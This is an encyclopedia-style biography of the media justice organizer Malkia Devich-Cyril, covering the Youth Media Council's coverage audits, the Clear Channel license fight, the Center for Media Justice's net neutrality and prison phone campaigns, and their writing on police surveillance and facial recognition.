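# Malkia Devich-Cyril: founder of MediaJustice and digital rights organizer

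## From a Black Panther family to the Youth Media Council

Malkia Devich-Cyril (born 1974) is an American organizer, writer and speaker who helped coin the term "media justice," the view that who owns, regulates and appears in media and technology is a question of racial and economic justice. They started the Youth Media Council (YMC) in Oakland, California, in 2001, turned it into the national organization now called MediaJustice, and led it until the end of 2019. Devich-Cyril uses the pronoun "they"; older articles use "she" and the name Malkia Cyril.

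Devich-Cyril grew up in Bedford-Stuyvesant, a largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn, New York. Their mother, Janet Cyril, belonged to the Black Panther Party, whose members called the party's children "cubs". In Crossing East's oral history *Malkia Cyril*, Devich-Cyril recalled that their mother edited the party's newspaper and coordinated its breakfast program. Devich-Cyril composed their first poem, about Haitian refugees, at age five while sitting on her shoulders at a protest. They learned to read on the floor of Liberation Bookstore in Harlem, according to KQED's *Lessons From Growing Up as a Black Panther 'Cub'*. When they were 13, their mother took them to a Black writers' conference and introduced them to the poet Audre Lorde, who became a mentor.

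Much of what Devich-Cyril learned from this childhood was about the press. When they were small, the party in New York had already collapsed after years of pressure from the police and the FBI. In *Malkia Cyril on Media Justice*, an interview from about 2009, they told Mukhopadhyay that biased coverage had helped destroy it. They said the public accepted the searches, charges and long sentences because it saw a distorted image of the Panthers, who had no mass platform from which to answer. They also told KQED that the biggest lesson was about patriarchy, because the government had exploited distrust between men and women inside the party.

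Devich-Cyril earned a bachelor's degree from Sarah Lawrence College, near New York City. Their poems appeared in *Aloud* (1994), an anthology from the Nuyorican Poets Café, and their writing in *Afrekete* (1995), a collection of Black lesbian writing. They then moved to California, probably in 1995 or 1996. *Youth Media Council*, a biography from the council's own website written when Devich-Cyril was 30, credits them with nine years of work in the San Francisco Bay Area. Sarah Holder, a reporter for the news site CityLab, dates the move to the mid-1980s. That cannot be right, because Devich-Cyril turned 11 in 1985 and met Lorde in New York at 13, so "mid-80s" is probably a slip for "mid-90s".

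In the Bay Area, Devich-Cyril trained with two linked organizations, the Center for Third World Organizing and the Applied Research Center. The first began in Oakland in 1980 and, according to Prashad, made race central to community organizing when better-known groups did not. Gary Delgado, one of its founders, set up the Applied Research Center a year later to supply the network with analysis, according to the center, now called Race Forward. Devich-Cyril also worked with homeless youth in Alameda County and wrote for an advocacy magazine, Race File, while trying to get young people of color quoted in the news. Devich-Cyril told Holder that it felt like treading water because newspapers were closing, journalists of color were losing their jobs, and there was no mechanism for getting those voices heard.

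### Counting the coverage

The YMC grew out of We Interrupt This Message, a national center that trained activists to deal with the press. Democracy Now! reported that young people in the center's workshops wanted to learn how to document a news outlet's prejudice and hold the outlet to account, as well as how to get quoted. The center spent a year with Youth Force, a youth-led group in the South Bronx, studying how the New York Times covered youth crime.

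The Oakland council did the same kind of work on local outlets. MediaJustice dates the council's start to 2001. Wikipedia's *Center for Media Justice* and an old press text from the Center for Media Justice give 2002, but 2001 is the better date because the council's website listed a report from that year. By about 2005, representatives of 17 Bay Area youth organizations sat on the council, most of them from groups working on schools, immigrant rights or juvenile justice.

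Its method was simple enough for teenagers to carry out. Volunteers chose a period when politicians were arguing over youth policy, such as the debate on Proposition 21, a California measure that raised penalties for young offenders. They read the news coverage from that period, noted how young people were portrayed and who got to speak, compared the coverage with crime trends, and tried to meet the journalists. Holder reports that in a 1996 poll, more than half of Californians said juveniles committed most violent crime, when the true share was 13 percent.

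For the best-known report, MediaJustice's *Speaking for Ourselves* (2002), Bay Area high school students followed the news on KTVU Channel 2, the local Fox affiliate, for three months. They credited the station with toning down its stories on school shootings but concluded that crime still dominated its coverage of youth, and they made nine recommendations to journalists. In another project, the council and formerly incarcerated young people monitored a Northern California newspaper. According to Youth Media Reporter, they found that stories about youth were mostly about crime and seldom quoted young people.

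Volunteers with a cause are not neutral coders, but professional researchers found much the same. A 2001 review of crime coverage, described in Media Awareness Project's *Report Faults Coverage Of Crime*, found that young people made up 14.1 percent of violent crime arrests in California but appeared in 70 percent of local television stories about violence. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a story can involve a young person as a victim. Researchers who watched 214 hours of California local news also found a direct link between youth and violence on screen, according to Nieman Reports' *Youth and Race on Local TV News*.

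The researchers differed from the council over causes and remedies. Lori Dorfman, a co-author of the 2001 review, said that crime is cheap and easy to cover. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *News coverage skews picture of youth crime* reports that the review recommended that newsrooms add context and voluntarily audit themselves. Devich-Cyril thought that presenting findings politely would not be enough. They argued that people were deciding to imprison the young and cut school budgets based on what they saw on the news, so young people needed power over it.

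### The Clear Channel campaign

The council tried to get that power from Clear Channel Communications, then the world's largest radio broadcaster. *Broadcasting Justice* (Soriano and Espinoza, 2006) gives the fullest account; both writers took part, and Jen Soriano was the council's program director. In October 2001 Clear Channel laid off Davey D Cook, a DJ and the community affairs director at the San Francisco hip-hop station KMEL, after he aired comments by Barbara Lee, an Oakland congresswoman, against the war in Afghanistan. Local activists believed the layoff was political. By August 2002 the council had joined arts and media groups in a Community Coalition for Media Accountability, and that fall ten listeners monitored 24 of KMEL's rush-hour broadcasts and four episodes of its weekly talk show. Their report, *Is KMEL the People's Station?*, accused the station of shutting out local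 artists and youth organizers and of dwelling on crime without discussing policy.

The coalition made its first gains through negotiation. In January 2003 Devich-Cyril and a group of young activists met KMEL's representatives. According to an article reposted on the forum Trueskool, they complained that social justice groups had had no access to the airwaves since Clear Channel took over in 1999. That year the station gave the coalition two hours of live radio on police brutality and neighborhood violence, and it began to play local musicians regularly. Davey D told Democracy Now! that for many of the musicians news was fine, but their grievance was that nobody played their records. He said the organizers sat down and asked where the station was weak.

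In 2005 the council demanded more. Every radio license in California was due to expire that December, and the public could object from August 1 to November 1, an opportunity that comes once every eight years. AlterNet's *Talk Back to Your Radio* (2005) reported that the council wanted 50 percent community-based programming and would otherwise ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to revoke the licenses of KMEL, KYLD and the talk station KNEW. Six young trainees collected nearly 1,800 postcards. On October 28 the council and Media Alliance, a San Francisco group founded by progressive journalists, filed petitions against those three stations and KSJO in San Jose. A resolution before the San Francisco Board of Supervisors cited the petition against KNEW.

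Makani Themba-Nixon and Nan Rubin describe a famous precedent for the tactic in *Speaking for Ourselves*, a 2003 article in The Nation with the same title as the KTVU report. In the 1960s, civil rights activists in Jackson, Mississippi, monitored two television stations that ignored Black viewers, petitioned the FCC, lost, and went to court. The judges ruled that the station WLBT should forfeit its license and that members of the public had the right to bring such a case.

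By 2005 the law was much less favorable to license challenges. The FCC had scrapped its specific programming requirements in 1981, and under a 1996 act it had to renew a license if the station had served the public interest and had no serious violations or pattern of abuse. In the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order and Notice of Apparent Liability* (2007), the chief of its Media Bureau renewed all four licenses. The bureau objected that the council had sampled only about three weeks of an eight-year term and had never defined "public affairs" programming. It considered the council's study of KMEL irrelevant because it measured bias, and noted that the study of KNEW showed one host discussing local issues in 28 percent of the programs sampled and local events in 45 percent. The bureau also rejected the complaint that KNEW's hosts incited violence against Muslims and immigrants, answering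 that free speech protects insulting programs and that no court had found incitement. Clear Channel had made similar arguments, citing its weekly public affairs shows and the First Amendment.

The bureau upheld one of the council's charges, that KSJO had falsely certified in its application that it had broken no rules. The FCC had cited the station twice in 2000 over indecent broadcasts. The bureau found no intent to deceive and proposed a $10,000 fine. It proposed a second $10,000 fine because KNEW was missing records, a problem the company had itself disclosed.

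The objection about sampling is fair, but few volunteer groups could prove what the FCC requires across eight years of radio. The agency defers to a broadcaster unless its choice of issues is unreasonable or discriminatory, or it offers almost no programming on local issues.

The people who ran the campaign disagreed about what it had won. Soriano and Espinoza wrote in June 2006 that "victories abound". In the same year Taishi Duchicela, an organizer at the council, said in Free Press' *Clear Channel Must Answer for Racist, Violent Broadcasts* that they had seen no positive changes in how the company operated. Devich-Cyril later told Holder that the campaign got local news back on some channels, and that activists then used it to organize against a pro-policing measure in Oakland. This account rests on Devich-Cyril's word. If the channels included KMEL or KYLD, the news must have returned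 after October 2005, when Soriano declared to the FCC that she had never heard a local newscast on either. The two hours of airtime and the local music are more certain gains, and they came before anyone filed a petition.

Devich-Cyril concluded that they wanted to work on "the mechanisms not the narratives". They told Holder that they first had this thought at Race File, before the council existed, but the council's early reports were entirely about narratives. It began to work on the mechanisms with the license fight. Devich-Cyril said the victories were narrow but taught the organizers that laws, regulators and other decision makers shape the stories. This also meant that a group confined to young people in the Bay Area was too small for the job, and in the mid-2000s the council began to become a national organization.

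### What "media justice" meant

The name for this larger project was already a few years old. In August 2002 the Highlander Research and Education Center, a Tennessee school with a long civil rights history that trains organizers, brought together grassroots activists to discuss media strategy. Themba-Nixon and Rubin write that by the end, the meeting had become the Highlander Media Justice Gathering, and the participants had decided they could no longer treat media as secondary to their other causes.

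The board of MediaJustice says that Devich-Cyril "helped coin" the term there. MediaJustice's *The South Births Movement* also names Themba-Nixon, Rubin and members of the YMC and Media Alliance among those who launched the movement. Another Oakland group, Third World Majority, taught women and young people of color to make their own media. *Take the Red Pill of Media Justice* says the group wanted media structures free of corporate control and accountable to the communities they cover. Art McGee, a technology expert who was planning a media justice summit, took as the model the environmental justice movement, in which people of color and the poor had raised concerns that mostly white groups like the Sierra Club left out.

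In this comparison, the Sierra Club's counterpart was the movement for "media reform" or "media democracy", which fought corporate mergers and looser ownership rules. Napoli (2007), in *Public Interest Media Activism and Advocacy as a Social Movement*, treated all these names as rival frames within one movement, which he called "media reform" for brevity. Themba-Nixon (2003), in *Pleading Our Own Cause*, saw deeper differences. Reformers preferred "content neutral" rules, which limit how many stations a company may own but don't regulate what it broadcasts. Themba-Nixon argued that this let reformers ally with right-wing broadcasters but meant dropping the issue that angered people of color most, racist content.

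At a national media reform conference in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2003, Devich-Cyril said that reforming the media was not enough "because we never had the media" (Van Slyke, *Media Reform vs. Media Justice*). In a speech to the 2005 conference in St. Louis, they argued that there was no democratic golden age to restore, because the founders wrote about a free press while building a slaveholding economy (Democracy Now!, *As CPB Faces Massive Funding Cuts*). This was a reply to reformers who invoked Jefferson and Madison and a free press since lost to monopoly. Devich-Cyril also said that citizenship could not guarantee the right to communicate, since that left out undocumented immigrants and prisoners, and that a press could not be free while the people who used it were not.

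Reformers mostly agreed. Van Slyke, who is white, said the Madison conference had felt like "a white family reunion" and praised the young speakers of color. The St. Louis organizers gave Devich-Cyril a place in the opening session, where Janine Jackson of the watchdog group FAIR made a similar argument, and Free Press, the leading reform organization, publicized the case against Clear Channel. But reformers did not share control, and Jared Ball, a professor who trained young people of color in radio, argued in AlterNet's *How Old School Could Meet New School* (2005) that they should also be invited to the planning and funders' meetings.

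The reformers' better argument for a bipartisan coalition was that a mass movement needs members who disagree about nearly everything else. One of the conference's organizers said three million people rose up against media consolidation in 2003. Even so, attendees in St. Louis disagreed about whether to work with the right, according to Frugal Fun's *The National Conference on Media Reform*, and some feared that an alliance with groups like the National Rifle Association would backfire. Years later, Themba-Nixon (2009) was still arguing against this view in *Mainstreams and Margins*, saying that the movement had won bipartisan support by leaving Jackson and the Black freedom struggle out of its story.

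The Clear Channel ruling gave the reformers some support on this point, because it showed how little an American regulator will do about even offensive content. Devich-Cyril's preference for mechanisms over narratives also brought them closer to the reformers. By about 2009, Devich-Cyril was telling Mukhopadhyay that the difference between media justice and media reform was "small". Reform meant lobbying Congress and the FCC, which depended on insiders with access. The movement needed those insiders, but it also needed a mass base outside Washington to push them.

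## Building the Center for Media Justice and its network

The council became the Center for Media Justice (CMJ) over about a year. According to MediaJustice's board, Devich-Cyril remade it in 2008 with support from Jen Soriano and Amy Sonnie, a writer and librarian. Elsewhere, MediaJustice says the same three people founded the organization in 2009. The later date probably refers to its legal status, because the new group received its federal tax exemption on April 1, 2009, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. Idealist's *MediaJustice* gives a third date, 2002, which is wrong for CMJ but which some sources give for the start of the youth council.

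The new organization helped local groups get their arguments into the press, and it campaigned on media policy. Devich-Cyril told Mukhopadhyay about their favorite example of the press work, in Bayview Hunters Point, one of San Francisco's last Black neighborhoods. A tenants' and workers' group called POWER wanted half the homes in a planned 10,000-unit development to be affordable to people earning $40,000 or less. CMJ trained POWER's members as spokespeople, pitched their stories to newspapers and made an online advertisement. Devich-Cyril said the ballot measure lost by only a few points and still raised the guaranteed share of affordable housing from 25 to 35 percent. Voters rejected it in June 2008 by more than 20 points, but the campaign may still have won concessions from the developer.

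### The network

CMJ relied on the Media Action Grassroots Network (MAG-Net) for policy campaigns. The YMC, Media Alliance, Reclaim the Media and Media Tank had piloted the network in 2004 with support from the Media Democracy Fund. It became a CMJ project in 2008. Regional organizations called anchors led the network with CMJ's staff, and a larger number of community groups joined as affiliates. The leaders met once a year to choose priorities and tactics. One anchor, Main Street Project, hosted the fourth meeting in Minneapolis, according to MediaJustice.

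Members compared methods in a "learning community" and could apply to a members-only action fund, according to the Center for Media Justice's *Media Action Grassroots Network*. In return, InfluenceWatch reports, member groups agreed to mobilize their own supporters for the shared campaigns. This allowed a small office in Oakland to hold protests in many cities at once. CMJ later added CultureSHIFT, a training program for organizers.

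MAG-Net also had a platform of ten demands, each beginning "We want," as in the Black Panther Party's 1966 ten-point program. A group could join because of any one of the demands, which included an affordable and open internet, community-owned networks, limits on surveillance, and an end to corporate personhood.

Sources differ on the network's size. Devich-Cyril told Mukhopadhyay in about 2009 that it had over 100 member organizations. Devich-Cyril's Common Dreams biography gives 175, and Color Of Change's *Media Action Grassroots Network* gives more than 175 affiliates, not counting the voting members. But a court brief that the network joined in September 2015 and the board's 2019 letter both give "over 100". All these figures are consistent with "over 100", the safer number, but they don't show steady growth.

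The board's claims about CMJ's own growth need more correction. Its letter credits Devich-Cyril with doubling the annual operating budget to over $2 million in their final two years, while they were also caring full-time for their wife, Alana, who had cancer. Tax filings published by ProPublica give these figures:

| Year ending June | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $0.77 million | $1.22 million |
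| 2018 | $2.07 million | $1.57 million |
| 2019 | $1.86 million | $1.69 million |
| 2020 | $2.88 million | $1.89 million |
| 2021 | $5.04 million | $2.34 million |

Spending rose by 56 percent between the 2017 and 2020 fiscal years and passed $2 million only after Devich-Cyril stepped down as director. Revenue more than doubled, but from an unusually bad year. The board may have been referring to an approved budget rather than actual spending. InfluenceWatch quotes the 2020 figures accurately but labels them "2019", the year that fiscal year began.

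The letter also says that CMJ grew from a small staff in Oakland to 14 people in 8 locations. ProPublica's summaries don't include a headcount, but combined salaries and executive pay rose by about two-thirds between the 2017 and 2020 fiscal years, so the staff clearly grew. Some staff may have worked outside Oakland before this growth, since Idealist's profile, which uses the organization's old name, mentions staff in Chicago and New York.

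In 2019 CMJ shortened its name to MediaJustice, and MAG-Net became the MediaJustice Network. According to MediaJustice, an exhibit that year at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco covered the organization's history.

### Net neutrality as a civil rights issue

The network's largest campaign was for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block, slow or charge extra for particular lawful traffic. Without this rule, a cable company could deliver a news site quickly if its owner paid and slow down a rival that didn't.

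Few people in the debate openly opposed this principle, but they disagreed over which law the FCC should use to enforce it. In January 2014 a federal appeals court threw out the core of the agency's 2010 rules because the FCC had imposed a telephone company's duties on a service it did not classify as telecommunications. The FCC could try again under Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires it to encourage the spread of broadband. Or it could do what CMJ wanted and reclassify broadband under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers telephone companies and forbids unreasonable discrimination.

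Devich-Cyril made the racial argument for net neutrality in an essay for Common Dreams (2014). They wrote that Black Lives Matter began on social media as a response to the acquittal of George Zimmerman, who had killed the Black teenager Trayvon Martin. Black Twitter users then broke the story of the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, ahead of the big broadcasters. Online, Black speakers did not depend on editors and owners as they did on television and in newspapers, but they might have to pay to be heard if internet providers could charge for faster delivery.

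In a February 2015 interview with Truthout, Devich-Cyril said, "I can't own a TV station, but I can own a website." The fight with KMEL had shown why this mattered, since the young activists had needed the station's consent for every hour on air. Devich-Cyril called net neutrality a Civil Rights Act for the internet. Schoolwork, job applications and politics had all moved online, so slower connections would put poor people at a disadvantage in all three. Devich-Cyril said that no network was truly neutral and that net neutrality rules would only stop providers from making the internet less fair.

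The Ferguson example shows how much Black organizers gained from an open internet, but it doesn't show that regulation had kept it open. Brown died in August 2014, seven months after the court had thrown out the rules, so the story spread when most providers were under no enforceable federal ban on blocking or discrimination. Political blocking by carriers was also rare. *Anything but Neutral*, Sarah Lawrence College's profile of Devich-Cyril, takes its example from Canada, where the provider Telus blocked the website of a union that was threatening to strike in 2005. Devich-Cyril's argument therefore rested mostly on what carriers would have the power and motive to do.

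### The civil rights groups that disagreed

Many of the best-known civil rights organizations opposed Title II, including the NAACP, the National Urban League and Jesse Jackson's Rainbow PUSH Coalition. The fullest version of their case is MMTC's *Brief Amicus Curiae of Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council* (2015). MMTC had worked since 1986 for minority jobs and ownership in communications. More than 45 organizations had raised similar concerns with the FCC.

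MMTC's argument began with people who had no broadband. It argued that networks are expensive and that a company that fears price controls or years of litigation will build less, probably cutting back first in poor and rural areas, where it expects the lowest returns. MMTC cited a 2010 Justice Department warning that price regulation could undermine investment, and an estimate that the industry had invested $1.2 trillion since 1996 under light regulation. The carriers made the same case, and AT&T sent the FCC predictions from several experts that Title II would discourage investment. According to a New York Times report excerpted by HughPickens.com in *Civil Rights Groups Divided On Net Neutrality*, Jackson told the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, that many poor people still had no broadband and could not survive a slower lane at a higher cost.

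MMTC was especially worried about mobile phones, which many people of color used as their main internet connection. Some carriers offered "zero rating", which lets customers use certain services without using up their monthly data. MMTC saw this as a discount for people who needed one, and objected to the FCC's review of such plans. Supporters of strict rules saw it as letting a carrier choose which websites were free.

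Beyond these practical points, MMTC had a deeper objection that treating all data equally does not mean treating people equally. *From Net Neutrality to Net Equality* (McMurria, 2016) traces this objection through MMTC's filings. MMTC's coalition compared net neutrality to New Deal programs that were neutral on paper but widened the gap between Black and white Americans. It pointed out that Black entrepreneurs received only 1 percent of venture capital for internet companies, and that an open network would not change this. It also argued that if providers could not charge heavy users more, poorer people who used little data might pay part of the cost.

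As an alternative, MMTC told a Senate committee that it wanted rules under Section 706, with a presumption against paid fast lanes and enforcement modeled on the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination.

The Open Internet Civil Rights Coalition (2015), which included CMJ and MAG-Net, answered this proposal well by telling the court that nobody had shown how the FCC could adopt such rules without Title II. The 2014 ruling had made that very difficult. On investment, Center for Media Justice's *The 6 Most Important Things to Know About Net Neutrality* (2015) noted that the FCC planned to waive rate regulation, and that executives of Verizon, Charter and Time Warner Cable had told investors they would keep building. Executives like to reassure shareholders, but they can be sued for misleading them, so these statements deserve more weight than the carriers' warnings to a regulator. They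 don't show what would have happened in the poorest neighborhoods, though, which was MMTC's real concern.

Devich-Cyril also attacked the other groups' motives. In Common Dreams they wrote that the National Urban League was defending policies that made money for Comcast and its other telecommunications donors, and that its chief executive earned ten times as much as the average Black worker. Free Press' *Civil-Rights Groups Should Support Net Neutrality* likewise pointed to close ties between the older groups and the phone and cable companies. Such ties justify checking an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. CMJ also relied on donations, mostly from foundations, according to InfluenceWatch. MMTC had spent three decades pressing the FCC for measures that the big companies had not asked for, such as help for minority buyers of stations. In 1983 Wheeler, then the cable industry's chief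 lobbyist, declined to support provisions for Black ownership in a cable bill.

McMurria thought CMJ's side hoped to use the internet to bypass the institutions that had excluded people of color, while MMTC wanted those institutions to hire, fund and sell to them. In a reply to a draft of the article, Devich-Cyril agreed that net neutrality was not enough and called for universal access, community ownership and an end to high-tech surveillance. But they rejected the idea that the right corporate partnerships could deliver equality, and called it a myth that people of color could win at capitalism by playing it correctly.

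### What the campaign changed

CMJ joined the net neutrality coalition in 2008, and Devich-Cyril recalled that it was then one of the only member groups with a leader of color. In January 2014, Voices for Internet Freedom, a network of communities of color, hosted a town hall in Oakland with FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler. More than 200 people came. About thirty had time to speak, according to The Nation's *Will the FCC’s New Chairman Usher in a New Era*. That autumn, Amalia Deloney of CMJ told an FCC roundtable that internet providers could hinder people organizing against police brutality.

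In January 2015, organizers went to Washington to meet members of the Congressional Black Caucus and an FCC commissioner, as The Nation's *There's No #BlackLivesMatter Without Net Neutrality* reported. In February, MAG-Net held protests in several cities under the slogan #DontBlockMyInternet. By then, more than 100 civil rights and racial justice groups had asked for Title II regulation, according to CMJ. On February 26, the FCC applied Title II to both home and mobile internet connections.

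MediaJustice's board later called Devich-Cyril and the organization "integral" to this result, and Devich-Cyril told Sarah Lawrence that there would have been no victory without the civil rights strategy. Nobody can test that claim, because nearly four million people had written to the FCC, President Obama had endorsed Title II, and companies such as Etsy had lobbied for it. Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016), who studied the online debate, credited "a diverse set of actors" with changing the agency's position. The racial argument also barely appeared in the FCC's reasoning. McMurria found only a few references to racial inequality in the agency's nine roundtables, and the passages he quotes from the order are about innovation, investment, civic speech and the digital divide.

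The network's influence is easier to see among Black, Latino and Asian American politicians. Devich-Cyril said CMJ's main contribution was a decade of work on their three congressional caucuses, most of whose members came to support net neutrality. The NAACP also supported it by May 2018, when it backed a Senate vote to restore the rules. The campaign was not the only cause of this change, because net neutrality became a party issue after President Trump's FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. When the House voted to restore them in April 2019, no Democrat voted against it.

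A court upheld the 2015 rules in 2016, but the FCC repealed them after the change of government. The repeal took effect in June 2018, and an appeals court upheld it on October 1, 2019. In *How a Court Decision Against Net Neutrality Diminishes Black and Brown Voices*, Collette Watson called the ruling a setback for racial justice. But the same court refused to let the FCC ban all state rules in advance, and California's net neutrality law has been in force since 2021. A Democratic majority at the FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024. Another appeals court blocked them before they took effect and struck them down on January 2, 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. Under that ruling, the FCC cannot regulate broadband under Title II unless Congress or the Supreme Court intervenes, which leaves the issue to the states.

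Supporters of the 2015 rules feared that, without them, carriers would block racial justice groups. The repeal led to no well-known case of an American carrier doing so, though state laws and the prospect of new federal rules may have restrained the companies. Opponents feared that the rules would keep broadband out of poor neighborhoods, but the rules were not in force long enough to tell whether they would have.

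### Prison phone calls and the AT&T merger

The campaign on prison phone calls achieved more lasting results. A prison or jail usually lets only one company carry its calls, so the families who pay for them cannot switch. Many prisons and jails also take a share of the revenue, so they can profit from high prices. Before federal limits, a 15-minute long-distance call could cost up to $17. Martha Wright, a grandmother in Washington, D.C., had petitioned the FCC for relief in 2003, and MAG-Net was already campaigning on the issue when Devich-Cyril spoke to Mukhopadhyay in about 2009.

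In 2013 the FCC capped the price of calls between states from prisons and jails at 21 cents a minute, or 25 cents for collect calls. It also tried to cap the price of calls within a state, but a court ruled in 2017 that it lacked the authority. Congress granted that authority in a law named partly after Wright, which President Biden signed in January 2023. The next year the FCC set a cap of 6 cents a minute for prisons and large jails, with higher caps for smaller jails. Under a Republican majority, it then postponed the new caps. In October 2025 it voted to raise the prison cap to about 11 cents a minute from April 2026, or about $1.65 for a 15-minute call. The new cap includes an allowance for the prison's own costs.

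MediaJustice's board says only that Devich-Cyril helped to reduce the cost of prison phone calls, which is fair. The Skoll Foundation's *Steven Renderos*, a biography of Devich-Cyril's colleague and successor, overstates the result by crediting him with campaigns that "broke up" the prison phone monopolies. Prices fell, but Securus and ViaPath still dominate the business, and prisons still sign exclusive contracts.

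Devich-Cyril returned to the question of media ownership in October 2016, days after AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of CNN, HBO and the Warner Bros. studio, for about $85 billion. In an essay listed in The Nation's *Malkia Devich-Cyril*, they argued that the merger would erode equity in media and warned readers not to trust the company's "fake interest in racial justice". They were probably referring to a widely shared speech a few weeks earlier in which AT&T's chief executive had defended Black Lives Matter. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal on different grounds, arguing that it would raise prices for television customers. It lost in June 2018, and AT&T completed the purchase two days later. In April 2022, AT&T spun off the media business, which merged with Discovery.

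## The case against police surveillance and facial recognition

The open internet that Devich-Cyril defended also gave police new ways to watch the people who organized on it. Devich-Cyril wrote four essays about this danger between 2015 and 2020. They believed throughout that American police surveillance began under slavery. In 2015 they wanted democratic control over police technology, but by 2020 they wanted police to give up facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored photographs to identify or verify a person.

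### The FBI and Janet Cyril

Devich-Cyril's argument begins with the FBI's file on their mother. In *Watching the Black Body*, an essay in McSweeney's 2018 surveillance collection *The End of Trust*, Devich-Cyril wrote that their mother helped run mental health programs in New York's jails in the late 1970s. The FBI sent her file to the health agency that employed her and to corrections officers. The agency rebuffed the FBI, but corrections officials banned her from the jails, so she had to supervise her programs from elsewhere. Years later, she obtained the thick, heavily redacted file, which went back to the mid-1960s, through a public records request.

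Devich-Cyril opened the earliest of the four essays, *Black America's State of Surveillance*, with an account of an FBI visit to the family's home about two weeks before their mother died in January 2005. As they told it in Common Dreams, the agents demanded that she testify against other former Panthers in a secret proceeding, presumably a grand jury, or face arrest. She could no longer walk, and she refused.

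Both stories rest on Devich-Cyril's word, but the first resembles a known FBI tactic. Under COINTELPRO, a covert program to monitor and disrupt political groups, the FBI sometimes sent damaging material to members' employers. The program began in 1956 with the Communist Party as its target, and the FBI extended it to Black activists in the 1960s. The Senate's Church Committee later concluded that some of the tactics had increased the risk of death for the people targeted. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO in 1971, so if the story about the jails is accurate, the methods remained in use after that.

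### From slave passes to predictive policing

Devich-Cyril used this history to challenge the debate that followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency, in which many privacy advocates saw mass surveillance as the problem and targeted surveillance as the obvious alternative. Devich-Cyril argued in 2015 that police often chose their targets by race and then collected data on people who had nothing to do with any crime. They urged journalists not to "start the clock" at the point when privileged people discovered that they, too, were being watched.

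In *The Antidote to Authoritarianism* (2017), Devich-Cyril began their history of surveillance with their first known ancestor in the Americas, an Ashanti woman taken to Jamaica. The family knows she existed only because slaveholders recorded her as property, and Devich-Cyril called those records a form of surveillance. Enslaved people also needed passes to travel, and lantern laws in eighteenth-century New York required them to carry lanterns at night unless a white person was with them. Devich-Cyril wrote that these measures had become today's cellphone trackers, facial recognition and police body cameras, which serve much the same purpose.

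The analogy rests on the claim that technology gives more power to those who already have it. Predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur, is the clearest example. If police have made more arrests in Black neighborhoods than elsewhere for the same behavior, the data will show more crime there. The software will send officers back, and their new arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. Devich-Cyril called this "high-tech racial profiling".

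Some of the evidence in the 2015 essay is weaker than this reasoning. Devich-Cyril reported that about 75 percent of the people in one set of suspicious activity reports from Los Angeles were people of color, but people of color make up roughly 70 percent of the city's population. They also described "broken windows" policing, which cracks down on minor offenses, as New York's form of predictive policing, though it doesn't require forecasting. The history also doesn't establish the purpose of each new tool. After the killing of Michael Brown, many civil rights groups asked for body cameras because they hoped to watch the police.

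Devich-Cyril accepted that the public could also use technology to monitor the police. In 2015, their remedy was to ensure that both the technology and the police departments using it were "democratized". In 2017, they recommended rejecting high-tech policing and enforcing net neutrality, so that people could "watch back" by posting videos of police violence. Their position could also align with a technology company's, as it did in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The Intercept's *The FBI vs Apple Debate Just Got Less White* (2016) reported that CMJ signed a letter linking the dispute to surveillance of Black activists.

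### "Black Identity Extremists"

Devich-Cyril had a current example in an internal FBI assessment from August 2017, which warned that "Black Identity Extremists" were likely to attack police officers. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *MediaJustice, et al. v. Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al.*, the FBI based the assessment on six attacks and sent it to more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

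Devich-Cyril replied in the 2018 essay that no such movement existed. The attackers the FBI named, including the man who shot police officers at a Dallas protest in 2016, had acted alone and had no connection with one another or with Black Lives Matter. Devich-Cyril thought the category revived COINTELPRO with better technology and was meant to suppress dissent. They pointed to a 2017 government bulletin that attributed 49 killings between 2000 and 2016 to white supremacists, more than to any other domestic extremist movement. Devich-Cyril argued that the FBI would have concentrated on white supremacists if it cared most about safety.

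The criticism of the evidence is sound, since six unconnected attacks don't show that a movement exists. The claim about purpose is harder to prove. The written definition required unlawful force or violence, so joining a protest did not meet it. But a warning phrased in terms of Black identity could easily lead local officers to treat protesters as suspects, and by 2018 a Virginia state course for police included the category in its overview of domestic terror groups.

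The essay's main example of harm is less convincing. In December 2017, FBI agents arrested Rakem Balogun, a Black activist in Dallas, on a firearms charge. He spent five months in custody before the case collapsed. Devich-Cyril wrote that Balogun was arrested for a Facebook post criticizing police. At his detention hearing, however, the FBI cited posts that appeared to celebrate the killing of officers. Such posts go beyond criticism, though they may still be protected speech.

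### Pressure on companies and a lawsuit against the FBI

Surveillance depends on data, so Devich-Cyril wanted the companies that held it to stop cooperating. Devich-Cyril had already seen this work against Geofeedia, a firm that let police search social media posts by location. In 2016 the ACLU of Northern California revealed that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were supplying Geofeedia with users' data. CMJ joined the ACLU affiliate and the racial justice group Color of Change in pressing the three companies to stop, and all three did. The success was limited, since another firm, Dataminr, used its access to Twitter to alert police to demonstrations during the 2020 protests.

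In 2018 CMJ and dozens of other civil rights groups demanded that Amazon stop selling its facial recognition tool, Rekognition, to the government. Amazon answered that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. Devich-Cyril replied that Amazon was assuming a fair society in which abuse was the exception, and that its customers were police forces that already abused Black people every day.

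In 2018 CMJ and the ACLU also requested records on how the FBI was using the "Black Identity Extremist" category. According to the ACLU, the FBI refused to search for some of the records and heavily redacted others. The two groups sued on March 21, 2019. During the case the FBI said that about one million pages of investigative records might be relevant. It also told members of Congress that it had stopped using the label and now counted such cases under "Racially or Ethnically Motivated Violent Extremism", which includes white supremacist violence. The ACLU inferred that investigations of Black activists were continuing under the new name. In June 2020 the ACLU and MediaJustice, as CMJ was by then called, filed a second request for records, about the new category.

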